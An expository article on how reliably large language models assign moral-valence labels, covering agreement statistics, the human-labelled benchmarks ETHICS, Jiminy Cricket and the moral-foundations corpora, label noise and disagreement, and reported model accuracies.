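# How reliably large language models label the moral valence of scenarios

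## What moral labelling is and how its reliability is measured

Moral labelling means marking a described action, or a piece of text, as morally good, bad or neutral. Psychologists use these labels to study how people argue about politics and everyday conduct. Computer scientists use them to test what AI systems know about ethics and to steer artificial agents away from harmful actions. People, usually trained students or crowd workers, did all of this labelling until the 2020s, when researchers began giving it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They did so mainly because a model costs far less and can label hundreds of thousands of texts.

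*Moral valence* is whether an action is good, bad or neutral. *Severity* is how good or bad the action is, on an ordered or numerical scale. For example, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, graded actions in text adventure games from 1 to 3, with attempted theft at 1, theft at 2 and murder at 3. An *annotator* is any person or model that assigns labels. The *ground truth* of a test is the set of labels that the testers treat as correct, which they usually build by combining several people's answers. As *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) points out, those people can be wrong too, so a model's "accuracy" is its agreement with other annotators.

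### Asking a model for a label

Suppose someone finds a wallet in the street and takes the cash out of it. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, use this case to show how much a detail can matter, since picking up a stray penny from the same street is usually acceptable. To label the wallet scenario, a researcher sends the model a prompt containing the description, a question (say, whether the person clearly should not have done this) and the permitted answers. The prompt also specifies the reply format, which is typically JSON, a plain-text notation that other programs can read. The whole reply might be one field named "immoral" with the value true. A script extracts the value and then processes the next scenario.

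Prompts used in real studies are short. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) told each model that it was an expert in moral psychology, asked it to mark each of five moral concerns as true or false depending on whether a text expressed it, and required only valid JSON in reply. They sent one text per query so that no text could affect the label of another.

They also set the *temperature* to 0.30. A language model writes by drawing each next word, or fragment of a word, from a weighted list of candidates, and the temperature controls how often it draws something other than the most likely one. Labels may not repeat exactly even at a temperature of zero. When *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* ran DeepSeek-V4 Pro Thinking repeatedly on a grammatical task, the chance-corrected agreement between runs stayed around 0.77 to 0.80 at temperatures from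 0 to 1. At 1.5 both runs failed outright, and failures of this kind came largely from replies that were no longer valid JSON.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) found similar variation in models' behaviour, rather than their labels. It tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, in a simulated insider-trading case. At a fixed temperature, the results varied by 3 to 10 percentage points between batches of 300 trials, and lowering the temperature did not reduce this variation. Some of it is sampling noise, since a percentage estimated from 300 trials has a standard error of up to about 3 points. Changing the temperature had a larger effect, shifting one model's result by as much as 48 points.

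Careful researchers report the model's temperature and ask for each label several times, in fresh sessions so that earlier answers can't affect later ones. Even then, the results are only loosely comparable with those from people. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), a study of how annotators divide up ancient myths, three models each did the task ten times in close succession, while a human expert did it three times with gaps of five weeks to ten months. The study rightly treats these as two different kinds of reliability, because a person's views can drift over ten months, whereas back-to-back runs of one model version measure only the randomness in its output.

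### Bad in one respect, or wrong overall

If the finder in the story took the cash to pay for a taxi that rushed an injured stranger to hospital, two annotators could label the action differently without either being mistaken. One might mark it as immoral because there is something bad about taking another person's money, even though other considerations may outweigh it. This is a *pro tanto* judgement. The other might leave it unmarked because the emergency outweighs the theft, which is an all-things-considered verdict.

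The distinction goes back to the British philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971), who held that morality contains several basic duties, such as keeping promises, repairing past wrongs and not harming others, and that these can conflict. Ross called them "prima facie" duties but regretted the phrase. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) explains that they are considerations that count for or against an act, rather than duties in the full sense. The Latin also wrongly suggests that they are mere appearances, which closer inspection might dispel. "Pro tanto" ("to that extent") avoids this second misunderstanding. Weighing the considerations is harder, and Ross thought, in *What Makes Right Actions Right*, that it could yield only a considered opinion. One would therefore expect annotators to differ more over verdicts than over whether an act has a bad side.

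Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, give the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner and comes across a drowning child on the way. Saving the child is right overall, but the promise still counts for something, which is why the friend is owed an apology afterwards. They also distinguish between two pairs of words that labelling prompts often use interchangeably. "Good" and "bad" come in degrees and leave room for a neutral middle, whereas an action is either "right" or "wrong". Labelling a scenario as good, neutral or bad is therefore a different task from labelling it as wrong or not wrong, regardless of any disagreement about the case.

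Researchers have used both kinds of question. For the adventure games, Hendrycks and colleagues labelled an action immoral if it was bad pro tanto. For the everyday scenarios of 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues asked for a verdict on whether the narrator clearly should not have acted that way. They left out dilemmas and assumed ordinary circumstances, so the two questions would usually get the same answer. "I broke into a building" therefore counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have good reason to do it. When a scenario states such a reason, the answers differ, and a model that answers a pro tanto prompt will lose marks against verdict labels. The lower score will look like poor moral judgement, but it comes from the mismatch between the prompt and the labels.

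### Moral Foundations Theory

Many studies ask for more than good or bad. The scheme they most often borrow is Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004 to explain why moral codes differ across cultures and yet resemble one another. It posits five basic concerns, each with a virtue and a matching vice:

- care and harm
- fairness and cheating
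- loyalty and betrayal
- authority and subversion
- sanctity (or purity) and degradation

Care and fairness protect individuals; the other three hold groups together.

*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) revised the list using questionnaire data from 25 populations. Critics had complained that the theory neglected equality, and the older questionnaire had performed poorly outside Western samples. The paper split fairness into *equality*, the concern that people receive the same treatment and the same shares, and *proportionality*, the concern that rewards and punishments match what people contributed or did. If waiters who worked unequal hours divide the tips evenly, they satisfy equality but violate proportionality. A person can care about both, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale. Because a five-part scheme has one "fairness" label where a six-part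 scheme has two, labels from the two schemes do not match one to one.

Foundation labels also do not always indicate valence. The prompt that Skorski and Landowska used has a single field for "care/harm", and a model should answer true both for a text that praises kindness and for one that deplores cruelty. Their example of a post that expresses care laments the separation of children from their families at a border. To label it correctly, the model has to detect that the writer is moralising and on what grounds, but it does not have to judge whether the separation was wrong. Success at this task is therefore only indirect evidence about how well a model labels moral valence.

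### What "reliable" can mean

Calling a model's labels reliable can mean that they are repeatable, that they agree with people's labels, or that they are valid. *Repeatability* means that the model gives the same item the same label when asked again. Repeatable labels can still be useless, since a model that calls everything immoral is perfectly repeatable. But repeatability matters because labels that change from run to run cannot all match a fixed answer key.

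*Agreement with people* is how closely the model's labels match human ones. *Validity* is whether a label measures the concept it is meant to measure. Fields use these terms differently. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* explains that medical statistics often uses "validity" for agreement with a gold standard and "reliability" for agreement between two raters. That usage suits a gold standard such as a biopsy better than one based on the opinions of five crowd workers.

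Pita (2026), in *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments*, shows how a model could agree with people and still lack validity. A text expressing moral outrage about something else may mention a president and use many words associated with authority, without taking a stance on whether anyone should obey or respect the president. A model that relies on vocabulary will wrongly label this text as being about the authority foundation. In a collection where people who mention presidents are mostly judging them as leaders, the same model will match the human coders nearly every time, so agreement scores will not reveal the problem. Comparing the model's reasons with people's reasons helps somewhat, but *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which makes that comparison, warns that a stated rationale is not evidence of what caused the label.

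### The agreement statistics

Two runs of a model label the same 100 scenarios. Both mark the same one as immoral, each marks 4 that the other does not, and neither marks the remaining 91. The runs agree on 1 + 91 = 92 scenarios, so *percent agreement* is 92%.

Some of the agreement between runs could be due to chance. Most agreement statistics therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance, Pe, from the observed agreement, Pa, and divide the result by the largest possible improvement over chance: (Pa − Pe) / (1 − Pe). The statistics differ in how they define chance.

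*Cohen's kappa* uses a chance agreement, Pe, equal to the agreement expected if two annotators kept their overall rates of marking but placed their marks at random. Here each run marks 5% of scenarios, so Pe is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, and kappa is 0.015 / 0.095, or about 0.16. *PABAK*, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, sets Pe at one half for two labels, whatever the marking rates. This reduces the formula to 2Pa − 1 and gives 0.84.

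*AC1* comes from the statistician Kilem Gwet. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) assumes that annotators guess on only some items, roughly as if tossing a coin, and label the rest correctly. If they guessed often, their labels would split almost evenly, so Gwet estimates the share of guessing as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average rate of marking. Half of all guesses agree by luck, so Pe is half of that, or 2p(1 − p). When p is 0.05, Pe is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.825 / 0.905, or about 0.91.

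*Balanced accuracy* compares labels with a ground truth. It is the average of the share of immoral scenarios that the annotator marked and the share of other scenarios that the annotator left unmarked. The formula is ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)], where TP and FN count the immoral scenarios marked and missed, and TN and FP count the other scenarios left unmarked and wrongly marked. If 5% of the scenarios were immoral, a model that never marked anything would score 95% on plain accuracy but only 50% on balanced accuracy.

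The table compares the example with two other cases. In one, the runs still disagree on 8 scenarios, but both mark 46 and both leave 46 blank. In the other, two annotators each mark 5% of scenarios without reading them. Balanced accuracy is calculated by treating one of the two sets of labels as the truth.

| Statistic | Chance agreement (Pe) | 1 shared mark, 91 shared blanks | 46 shared marks, 46 shared blanks | Random marks at 5% |
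|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | none | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.905 |
| Cohen's kappa | from each annotator's own rates | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0 |
| PABAK | ½ | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2p(1 − p) | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.895 |
| Balanced accuracy | none | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

*Krippendorff's alpha* is built on the same idea as kappa but is more flexible. According to *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, it works with any number of annotators and any kind of scale, and labels can be missing as long as every item has at least two labels. It can also weigh disagreements by their size, as *K-Alpha Calculator* describes. This suits severity ratings, where a 1 against a 3 should count for more than a 2 against a 3. However, alpha does not avoid the problem shown in the table, since it is also about 0.16 on the original 100 scenarios.

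### Why rare labels make the choice decisive

The agreement coefficients kappa, PABAK and AC1 have the same value when immoral and innocent scenarios are equally common. But most moral labels are rare, and 92% agreement can then look very poor or excellent, depending on the coefficient.

Kappa can fairly be criticised because it depends on how common immoral scenarios are, as well as on how accurate the annotators are. Suppose two annotators each label 95% of immoral scenarios and 95% of innocent ones correctly, and make their errors independently. The formula that Gwet derives for kappa gives 0.81 if half the scenarios are immoral, 0.45 if 5% are, and 0.14 if 1% are. A low kappa on rare labels is therefore weak evidence that annotators were careless, and kappas from collections with different rates of immorality are not comparable. The drop is still useful to anyone who plans to act on the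 labels, because when only 1% of scenarios are immoral, about five in six of those each annotator marks as immoral are innocent.

AC1 and PABAK have the opposite weakness, which seems more serious for language models. The annotators in the last column reach an AC1 of about 0.9 without reading a single scenario. Gwet's reasoning would exclude them, because it treats a guess as a coin toss and these annotators almost always guess "not immoral". But a model that answers "not immoral" whenever it is unsure behaves in much the same way, and AC1 would count those answers as real agreement. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* cautions that the verbal grades researchers attach to kappa, such as "almost perfect" for anything above 0.8, do not carry over to these measures. A model can also have a high AC1 between runs and still make many errors. In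 *Patronus*, a study of text-game agents, Sagar reports average AC1 values from 0.85 to 0.995 across labels, but fully agreed with only 70.7% of a sample of 150 judgements.

The simplest remedy is to report agreement on marks and on blanks separately. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* defines agreement on marks as twice the number of shared marks, divided by that same figure plus the number of disagreements, and defines agreement on blanks in the same way. For the two runs above, agreement is 182 / 190, or 96%, on what is innocent and 2 / 10, or 20%, on what is immoral.

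## The human labels and how far people agree on them

Most tests of moral labelling compare a model's labels with one of a few collections of human labels. ETHICS contains everyday scenarios, Jiminy Cricket contains text adventure games, and three other collections contain tweets, Reddit comments and news text that people coded for moral foundations. Their builders made different choices about whom to ask and which answers to keep, and those choices affect how high a model can score.

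### ETHICS

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the ETHICS dataset in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. It has more than 130,000 examples in five parts, but only the commonsense morality part covers moral valence directly. That part has roughly 21,800 scenarios. In each one, a narrator describes doing something, and the label marks whether the narrator clearly should not have done it.

The other four parts cover related questions. In the justice part (about 26,500 examples), people judged whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim that someone deserves something, was reasonable. The deontology part (25,300) is about duties and excuses. For example, someone asked to walk the dog could reasonably object that it went out half an hour ago, but not that the neighbours don't walk theirs. The virtue part (38,000) is about whether a trait such as "honest" fits a character.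 The utilitarianism part (22,800 pairs) is about which of two situations would be more pleasant for the person in it, which concerns well-being rather than conduct. A model's average over all five parts is therefore a poor measure of how well it labels valence.

The commonsense scenarios come from two sources. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote about 10,000 short scenarios. Each worker wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another, similarly worded, in which the narrator does not. Five other workers then labelled each scenario, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept it only if at least four of them agreed. All the workers were English speakers from the United States, Canada or Great Britain, and the researchers avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

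Another 11,000 scenarios, up to six paragraphs long, come from AITA, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers totaled the upvotes on comments that clearly gave each verdict. They kept a post only if it had at least 100 votes and at least 95% of them supported the same verdict, and they removed highly political or sexual posts. They then balanced the sample to include roughly equal numbers of each verdict.

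One of these two filters is much stricter than the other. Suppose 70% of people would call an action wrong. Five workers drawn at random would give at least four matching answers about 56% of the time, so the scenario would probably be kept. With 100 independent votes, it would have almost no chance of reaching 95% agreement. But Reddit votes aren't independent. Readers vote on other people's comments and may upvote one for its wit or advice, so 95% agreement among votes probably overstates the agreement among people.

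Hendrycks and colleagues also set aside about 1,000 long posts on which the vote was close to even, between 40% and 60%. These have no verdict and are used to test whether a model can tell that people disagree. *Scruples* (2020) also uses real anecdotes from people who ask an online community whether they have broken a norm, but for each one it records how the community's opinions were divided instead of a single verdict. It has 32,766 anecdotes and 626,714 judgements. The median anecdote has only eight judgements, so the recorded division is rough for most of them. If a community is evenly divided, eight independent judgements will split 6 to 2 or more unevenly in over a quarter of cases.

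ETHICS has two test sets for each part, an ordinary one and a "Hard Test". To build the Hard Test, the researchers repeatedly trained two small language models on 80% of the examples, tested them on the rest, and selected the examples on which the models did worst. This was meant to remove scenarios whose labels can be guessed from surface cues, such as a word that appears mostly in immoral scenarios. The Hard Test probably also contains more wrong labels than the ordinary set, because when an example is mislabelled, a classifier that judges it correctly is marked wrong. The researchers describe an additional round of consensus cleaning for the ordinary test set only.

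### Jiminy Cricket

For Jiminy Cricket, Hendrycks and colleagues labelled the source code of 25 text adventures by Infocom, in which the player types commands such as "take lamp" and reads what happens. A team of graduate and undergraduate computer science students learned the old programming language Infocom used, then spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of code and marking those that correspond to morally significant events. The modified games print a hidden identifier whenever a marked line runs, so a researcher can look up the label for anything an artificial player does, even if no human player ever tried it.

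Each label records the valence (positive or negative), whom the action affects (the player or others), and a degree from 1 to 3. An action can have several labels. The students marked an event if jurisprudence, deontology, virtue ethics, ordinary morality or utilitarianism would treat it as morally relevant. They assigned degrees by comparing the event with a list of examples, which grew as they worked.

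| Degree | Bad for others | Bad for self | Good for others | Good for self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | killing a person, torture | dying, being maimed | saving a life | being rescued from death, starting a relationship |
| 2 | theft, injury, killing an animal | concussion, risk of death | helping someone altruistically | a brief positive experience |
| 1 | trespassing, lying, eavesdropping | bad weather, a bad dream, gambling | feeding an animal, mending things | drinking water, brushing teeth |

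The columns for effects on the player mix morality with luck and include events with little or no moral weight, such as having a bad dream or brushing one's teeth. The labels for harm to others come closest to moral valence in the ordinary sense, and the main experiments with these games use only those labels.

The degrees also depend on the list of examples. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) had three annotators grade 229 acts from −2 to +2. Poisoning a neighbour's dog to make it suffer gets −2, the worst grade, whereas Jiminy Cricket puts killing an animal in the middle, next to theft. Drinking orange juice scores 0, but in Jiminy Cricket drinking water is mildly positive. A model that has learned one scale will look inaccurate on the other, even though neither scale is mistaken. The 2026 annotators also had to say, separately from their grade, whether each item was ambiguous,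 which takes little extra effort and keeps information that a single label loses.

Hendrycks and colleagues checked their game labels by having two annotators label the same 42 scenarios from three games. The annotators always agreed on valence and on whom the action affected, and they agreed on the degree 95% of the time. This suggests the rules are clear, but the test was small. Because the scenarios had already been picked out for the annotators, the test also didn't measure whether two people reading the same code would mark the same lines.

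### The 2022 check of the game labels

A larger check gave much lower figures. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) randomly sampled 210 game states that had a moral label. They showed each one, with the 15 turns before it, to five Mechanical Turk workers from a pool of 71. The workers first said whether the player's actions were morally significant. If so, they picked valence, target and severity, using the same list of examples as the students.

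The table shows how often the workers matched the original label and how often two workers matched each other. The last column is the chance agreement that the other figures imply, calculated by rearranging the formula for chance-corrected agreement.

| What has to match | Workers and original label | Two workers | Krippendorff's alpha | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morally significant | 81% | 73% | not given | – |
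| Valence | 67% | 83% | 0.30 | 76% |
| Valence and target | 50% | 70% | 0.30 | 57% |
| Valence, target and severity | 24% | 35% | 0.17 | 22% |

In the valence row, agreement was 83% but alpha was only 0.30, because two workers would have agreed 76% of the time by chance. Chance agreement was this high partly because most answers must have fallen on one side, and partly because the rule for agreement was lenient. Workers could tick several boxes, and two workers counted as agreeing if their answers overlapped at all. Someone who ticked both "bad for others" and "good for self" would agree with a colleague who ticked either one. The 83% therefore overstates how much the workers agreed, and alpha is the better measure.

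Some of the disagreement with the original labels arose because the workers answered a different question. The students made pro tanto judgements, which set aside the story so far, while the workers read the previous 15 turns and judged the act in context. The survey also asked about "the actions taken in this game", so some workers may have rated the whole excerpt rather than its last step. If the 81% and the 67% are both shares of all 210 states, workers who saw anything moral in a scene agreed with the original valence about 83% of the time, and roughly half of the mismatches in valence were disagreements about whether the scene was a moral matter at all.

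The severity result is harder to dismiss, because two workers gave the same full label only about a third of the time even with the students' own list of examples in front of them. Ammanabrolu and colleagues concluded that the finer labels were too noisy and scored their own game-playing agents on valence alone. That seems right, and the noise is a reason to distrust small differences in any score that adds up degrees of severity from these games.

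In this check, the workers could reject labels but could not point out immoral actions that the students had missed, because all 210 states already had a moral label.

### Tweets, Reddit comments and news

The *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020), the oldest of the three collections coded for moral foundations, contains 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, the 2016 US presidential election, #MeToo and Hurricane Sandy. At least three coders read each tweet and marked virtues and vices separately. This preserves some information about valence that later studies lose when they merge each virtue and its opposing vice into one foundation.

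The 13 coders were all undergraduates at the University of Southern California, and ten of them described themselves as liberal to some degree. On a questionnaire that scored the importance they gave to moral concerns from 0 to 5, they averaged 3.67 for care and 1.46 for purity. They were therefore judging which tweets expressed a concern with purity while, on average, giving it little importance themselves. Hoover and colleagues published this information so that other researchers could check whether the coders' backgrounds and values affected the labels.

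Hoover and colleagues also chose not to push coders to agree, because they considered moral content partly subjective and thought such pressure would hide real variation. The coders trained together and discussed disagreements early on, but the researchers encouraged them to avoid rules of thumb that would raise agreement at the expense of their own judgement, so low agreement in this corpus is partly deliberate.

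The tweets are not typical of Twitter because moral tweets were too rare for random sampling. Instead, for each topic, the team used software to score tweets by their similarity to each virtue and vice. They took the 500 highest-scoring tweets for each and added 500 with scores near zero. The share of tweets expressing a particular virtue or vice still varies widely by topic. About 2% of the All Lives Matter tweets express degradation, compared with 14% of those about Hurricane Sandy.

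Skorski and Landowska report that the Reddit corpus, which appeared in 2022, has 17,885 comments from 12 forums on politics and everyday life, with 61,226 annotations by six trained coders. Their figures for the Twitter corpus, 23 coders and 33,686 tweets, do not match the original paper. The Reddit coders used the newer six-part list of foundations, so a single "fairness" figure for this corpus presumably combines equality and proportionality.

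The news collection accompanies a word list called the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (2021). Skorski and Landowska report that 654 crowd workers supplied 73,001 annotations on 54,867 passages from outlets such as CNN, Fox News and the *Washington Post*. That is an average of 1.3 annotations per passage, so at least two-thirds of the passages have only one annotation and no second one to compare it with.

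Skorski and Landowska calculated PABAK, the adjusted kappa that sets chance agreement at one half, for each foundation:

| Foundation | Reddit | Twitter | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctity | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Loyalty | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Authority | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Care | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Fairness | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Any moral content | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

The perfect score in the bottom right corner is an artefact of the news data, which contain only positive marks. Annotators had no way to record that a passage expresses no moral concern, so they could not disagree about whether it does. The other scores in the news column are low, as one might expect from crowd workers with less training.

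The trained coders' figures look respectable, but the coders may have agreed much less on which comments to mark. A PABAK of 0.83 for sanctity on Reddit means that two coders gave the same answer on 91.5% of comments, and in most of those cases both may have left the label blank. If each coder marked, say, 6% of comments for sanctity, both would have marked only 1.75%, so just 29% of one coder's marks would match the other's. Hoover and colleagues saw the same pattern in the tweets, where the ordinary kappas were all low and rose after they adjusted for rarity.

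The bottom row is probably the most informative. Moral content of some kind is much more common than any single foundation, so less of the agreement comes from both coders leaving a label unmarked. Two trained coders who had studied the same codebook agree on whether a text has any moral content about 67% of the time for tweets and 69% for Reddit comments, compared with 50% for coin tosses.

### Duplicate rows in the Reddit corpus

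In 2026, while preparing a test set, Pita found that the public file of the Reddit corpus listed many judgements more than once, with the same coder and the same comment. The duplicates made up 25.1% of the rows and affected 42.6% of the comments. Researchers who combined the coders' answers by majority vote had therefore counted some coders' answers more than once. After Pita removed the duplicates, the positives for authority fell 38%, from 1,063 to 663. The corpus's creators confirmed the error in May 2026.

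A duplicated row can change a comment's label if ties count as positive. If one of three coders marks a comment for authority, the vote is 1 to 2 and the comment is negative. Repeating that coder's row makes the vote 2 to 2, so the comment becomes positive. If two coders mark the comment and the file repeats the third coder's "no", the vote is also tied, but the comment stays positive. Single duplicates can therefore only add positives, which may be why the error inflated the count so much.

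A model that correctly left such a comment unmarked would have lost credit for it. Authority scores based on the uncleaned file are therefore suspect. Comparisons between foundations could be too, since the duplicates may not have affected them all equally.

The cleaned labels are still contentious. Pita's test set counts 374 comments as positive for authority, but all the coders saw a concern with authority in only 57 of them.

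### What disagreement does to a score

Dataset builders can handle disagreement by discarding the items that cause it. The short ETHICS scenarios were written to be clear-cut, and any that workers disagreed on were removed. A high score therefore shows that a model can recognise conduct that nearly everyone in the sampled countries would call wrong, but it is weak evidence about harder cases. Filtering can also discard most of a collection. *Moral Association Graph* kept only the tweets from the Twitter corpus that either all coders or no coders labelled non-moral. This left 9,759 moral and 2,651 non-moral tweets, about a third of the original 35,108.

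If a dataset's builders keep every item, even an ideal annotator, who always gives the answer most such coders would give, will disagree with some of the labels. Coders agreed 69% of the time on whether a Reddit comment has moral content. If every comment divides opinion equally, that corresponds to a split of about 81 to 19, and the ideal annotator would match a single coder 81% of the time and the majority of three coders 90% of the time. At the other extreme, where some comments are unanimous and the rest split opinion evenly, the annotator would match the majority only 69% of the time. The ceiling for matching the majority of three therefore lies between 69% and 90%, depending on how the disagreement is spread. A model could exceed it only by learning the habits of the particular people who did the coding, which would not make it a better judge of moral content.

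Labels like these are still used for training as well as testing. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) contains Reddit posts about social groups, marked as moral or not by a classifier trained on the Reddit moral-foundations labels. ISAAC merges the foundations into one yes-or-no label, partly because classifiers perform unevenly on single foundations. That is a sensible reason, but the merged label relies on the distinction between moral and non-moral content, which the human coders drew with only 69% agreement. ISAAC also breaks ties in favour of "moral" to miss less moral content. Under this rule, duplicate rows create false positives, so it matters whether the training file was clean.

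So the same score can mean different things on different datasets. A score of 85% on moral content in Reddit comments could be close to the best possible. With the same score on the short ETHICS scenarios, a model would get about one in seven wrong, even though at least four out of five people had agreed on each answer.

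## Tests against human verdicts on everyday scenarios

The simplest way to test how well a model labels moral scenarios is to give it everyday ones and count how often its verdicts match people's. Researchers have used the commonsense part of ETHICS for this since 2020. The best model that year got nine in ten scenarios right on the ordinary test and fewer than two in three on the Hard Test.

### ETHICS in 2020

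Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned four language models, training them further on about 13,900 of the labelled scenarios. They did not fine-tune GPT-3, a far larger model, but put solved examples in its prompt, 32 for short scenarios and eight for long ones. For comparison, they also trained a simple classifier that averages the meanings of a scenario's words and ignores their order.

| Model | Ordinary test (%) | Hard Test (%) |
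|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Word averaging | 62.9 | 44.0 |
| GPT-3 | 73.3 | 66.0 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 85.1 | 59.0 |
| BERT-base | 86.5 | 48.7 |
| BERT-large | 88.5 | 51.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4 | 63.4 |

The two columns differ so much because the Hard Test consists of the scenarios on which two small classifiers did worst, a selection method called *adversarial filtering*. If most scenarios containing the word "stole" are immoral, a classifier will learn to rely on that word and will then fail on "I stole a glance at the clock", which therefore ends up in the Hard Test. Such cues point to the wrong answer more often than usual among scenarios selected this way, which is presumably why the word-averaging classifier did worse than guessing.

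The Hard Test is hardest for models that resemble the two classifiers, which were compressed versions of BERT and RoBERTa. BERT-base lost 38 points and RoBERTa-large lost 27. GPT-3 lost only seven and had the best Hard Test score, despite its poor result on the ordinary test. So part of the gap comes from the models' similarity to the classifiers used for filtering, rather than from a general weakness in moral judgement.

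The ordinary test scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers removed the hardest scenarios before drawing that test from the rest. The Hard Test contains about 18% of the whole collection. Weighting RoBERTa-large's two scores accordingly gives roughly 85%, which is probably a fairer estimate of its performance.

The pattern has persisted for models of this type. In *Ethic-BERT* (2025), a fine-tuned BERT scored 86.5% on the ordinary test and 50.0% on the Hard Test, almost exactly what BERT-base had scored five years earlier.

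### Models of 2025 and 2026

Large general-purpose models now do better than RoBERTa-large did, even without fine-tuning on ETHICS. In *ProMoral-Bench*, Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026) gave four such models short commonsense scenarios under ten kinds of prompt. They also built 200 new pairs by making small edits to existing scenarios. The edit reverses the correct verdict in half the pairs, as when shampoo in someone's coffee becomes sugar, and leaves it unchanged in the other half.

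| Model | Plain prompt (%) | Best prompt (%) | Originals of the pairs, plain prompt (%) | Edited versions, plain prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.6 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 94.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.7 | 93.9 | 96.5 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.6 | 92.8 | 97.0 | 92.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87.7 | 92.4 | 96.0 | 91.5 |

These figures are not strictly comparable with the 2020 figures, which cover long Reddit posts as well as short scenarios. Hard Test scores for models of this class are difficult to find, and the edited pairs are the nearest substitute. A model that relied on cue words would miss most of the reversed verdicts, which could lower its score on the edited versions by up to half. The models' scores actually fell by between 3.5 and 5.5 points. The edited sentences were also new, so the models could not have memorised their labels, as they might have for scenarios that had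 been public for years.

More elaborate prompts often lowered accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell to 72.7% when it was prompted to correct its first answer, though Thomas and colleagues ran their most expensive prompts on only 50 to 100 scenarios.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* reports similar results for slightly newer models and new human labels. The researchers picked 100 commonsense scenarios that seemed to require moral judgement rather than word matching, and three people labelled each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority on 91%, ChatGPT 5.2 on 93% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 94%. Gemma 27B, a much smaller open model, scored 92%. With only 100 scenarios, each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the differences are too small to rank the models reliably.

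Scores in this range may be close to the highest the labels allow. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues had ten workers in India relabel each short scenario in the ordinary test. The majority verdict matched the original label 93.9% of the time, and the researchers suspected that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings. The best models now match the labels about as often as the workers' majority verdict did.

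But a high score on a balanced test does not guarantee useful labels on ordinary text. With five solved examples in its prompt, GPT-4.1 found 98.1% of the unacceptable actions, but 7.5% of the actions it marked as unacceptable were acceptable. On a test with equal numbers of each, that means it wrongly marked about 8% of the acceptable actions. If only one action in twenty were unacceptable, the same error rates would make about six in ten of its marks wrong. The share of wrong marks on ordinary text would probably be lower, because the acceptable actions in ETHICS resemble unacceptable ones and most of those in ordinary text do not. Still, anyone who uses such a model to search for rare wrongdoing should check a sample of what it marks.

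### Delphi

Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, was an early attempt at a general moral labeller. According to Ammanabrolu and colleagues, researchers built it from T5-11B, a language model with 11 billion parameters, which they trained first on general commonsense questions and then on moral ones. Given a phrase such as "killing a bear", Delphi outputs a judgement such as "wrong". It can also give probabilities for "positive", "neutral" and "negative", so it can label the full range of moral valence, including neutral cases.

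Delphi's moral training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgements from five earlier datasets, including ETHICS and Scruples. People gave fewer separate opinions than this number suggests. According to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026), Delphi's creators used templates to turn existing labels into questions and answers, and generated logically paired statements to enlarge the collection. Because the Norm Bank includes ETHICS scenarios, ETHICS is not an independent test of Delphi.

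Delphi's creators presented the Norm Bank as a record of what participants thought, not as a standard of right conduct. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue that predicting such opinions is a different skill from moral reasoning. They compare Delphi to a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. That system would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, so it would not be good at mathematics. This is a strong objection to using Delphi as a moral adviser, but it matters less for labelling, where the aim is often to predict what people would say.

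For labelling, the more serious question is whose opinions the model predicts. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, mention critics who reject matching crowd workers' judgements altogether because the workers do not represent everyone the system affects. The training data can also carry social bias. Delphi's creators test for this by combining 38 statements about human rights with 213 kinds of people, which gives items such as "women have the right to equal pay". A model fails an item if it denies the right.

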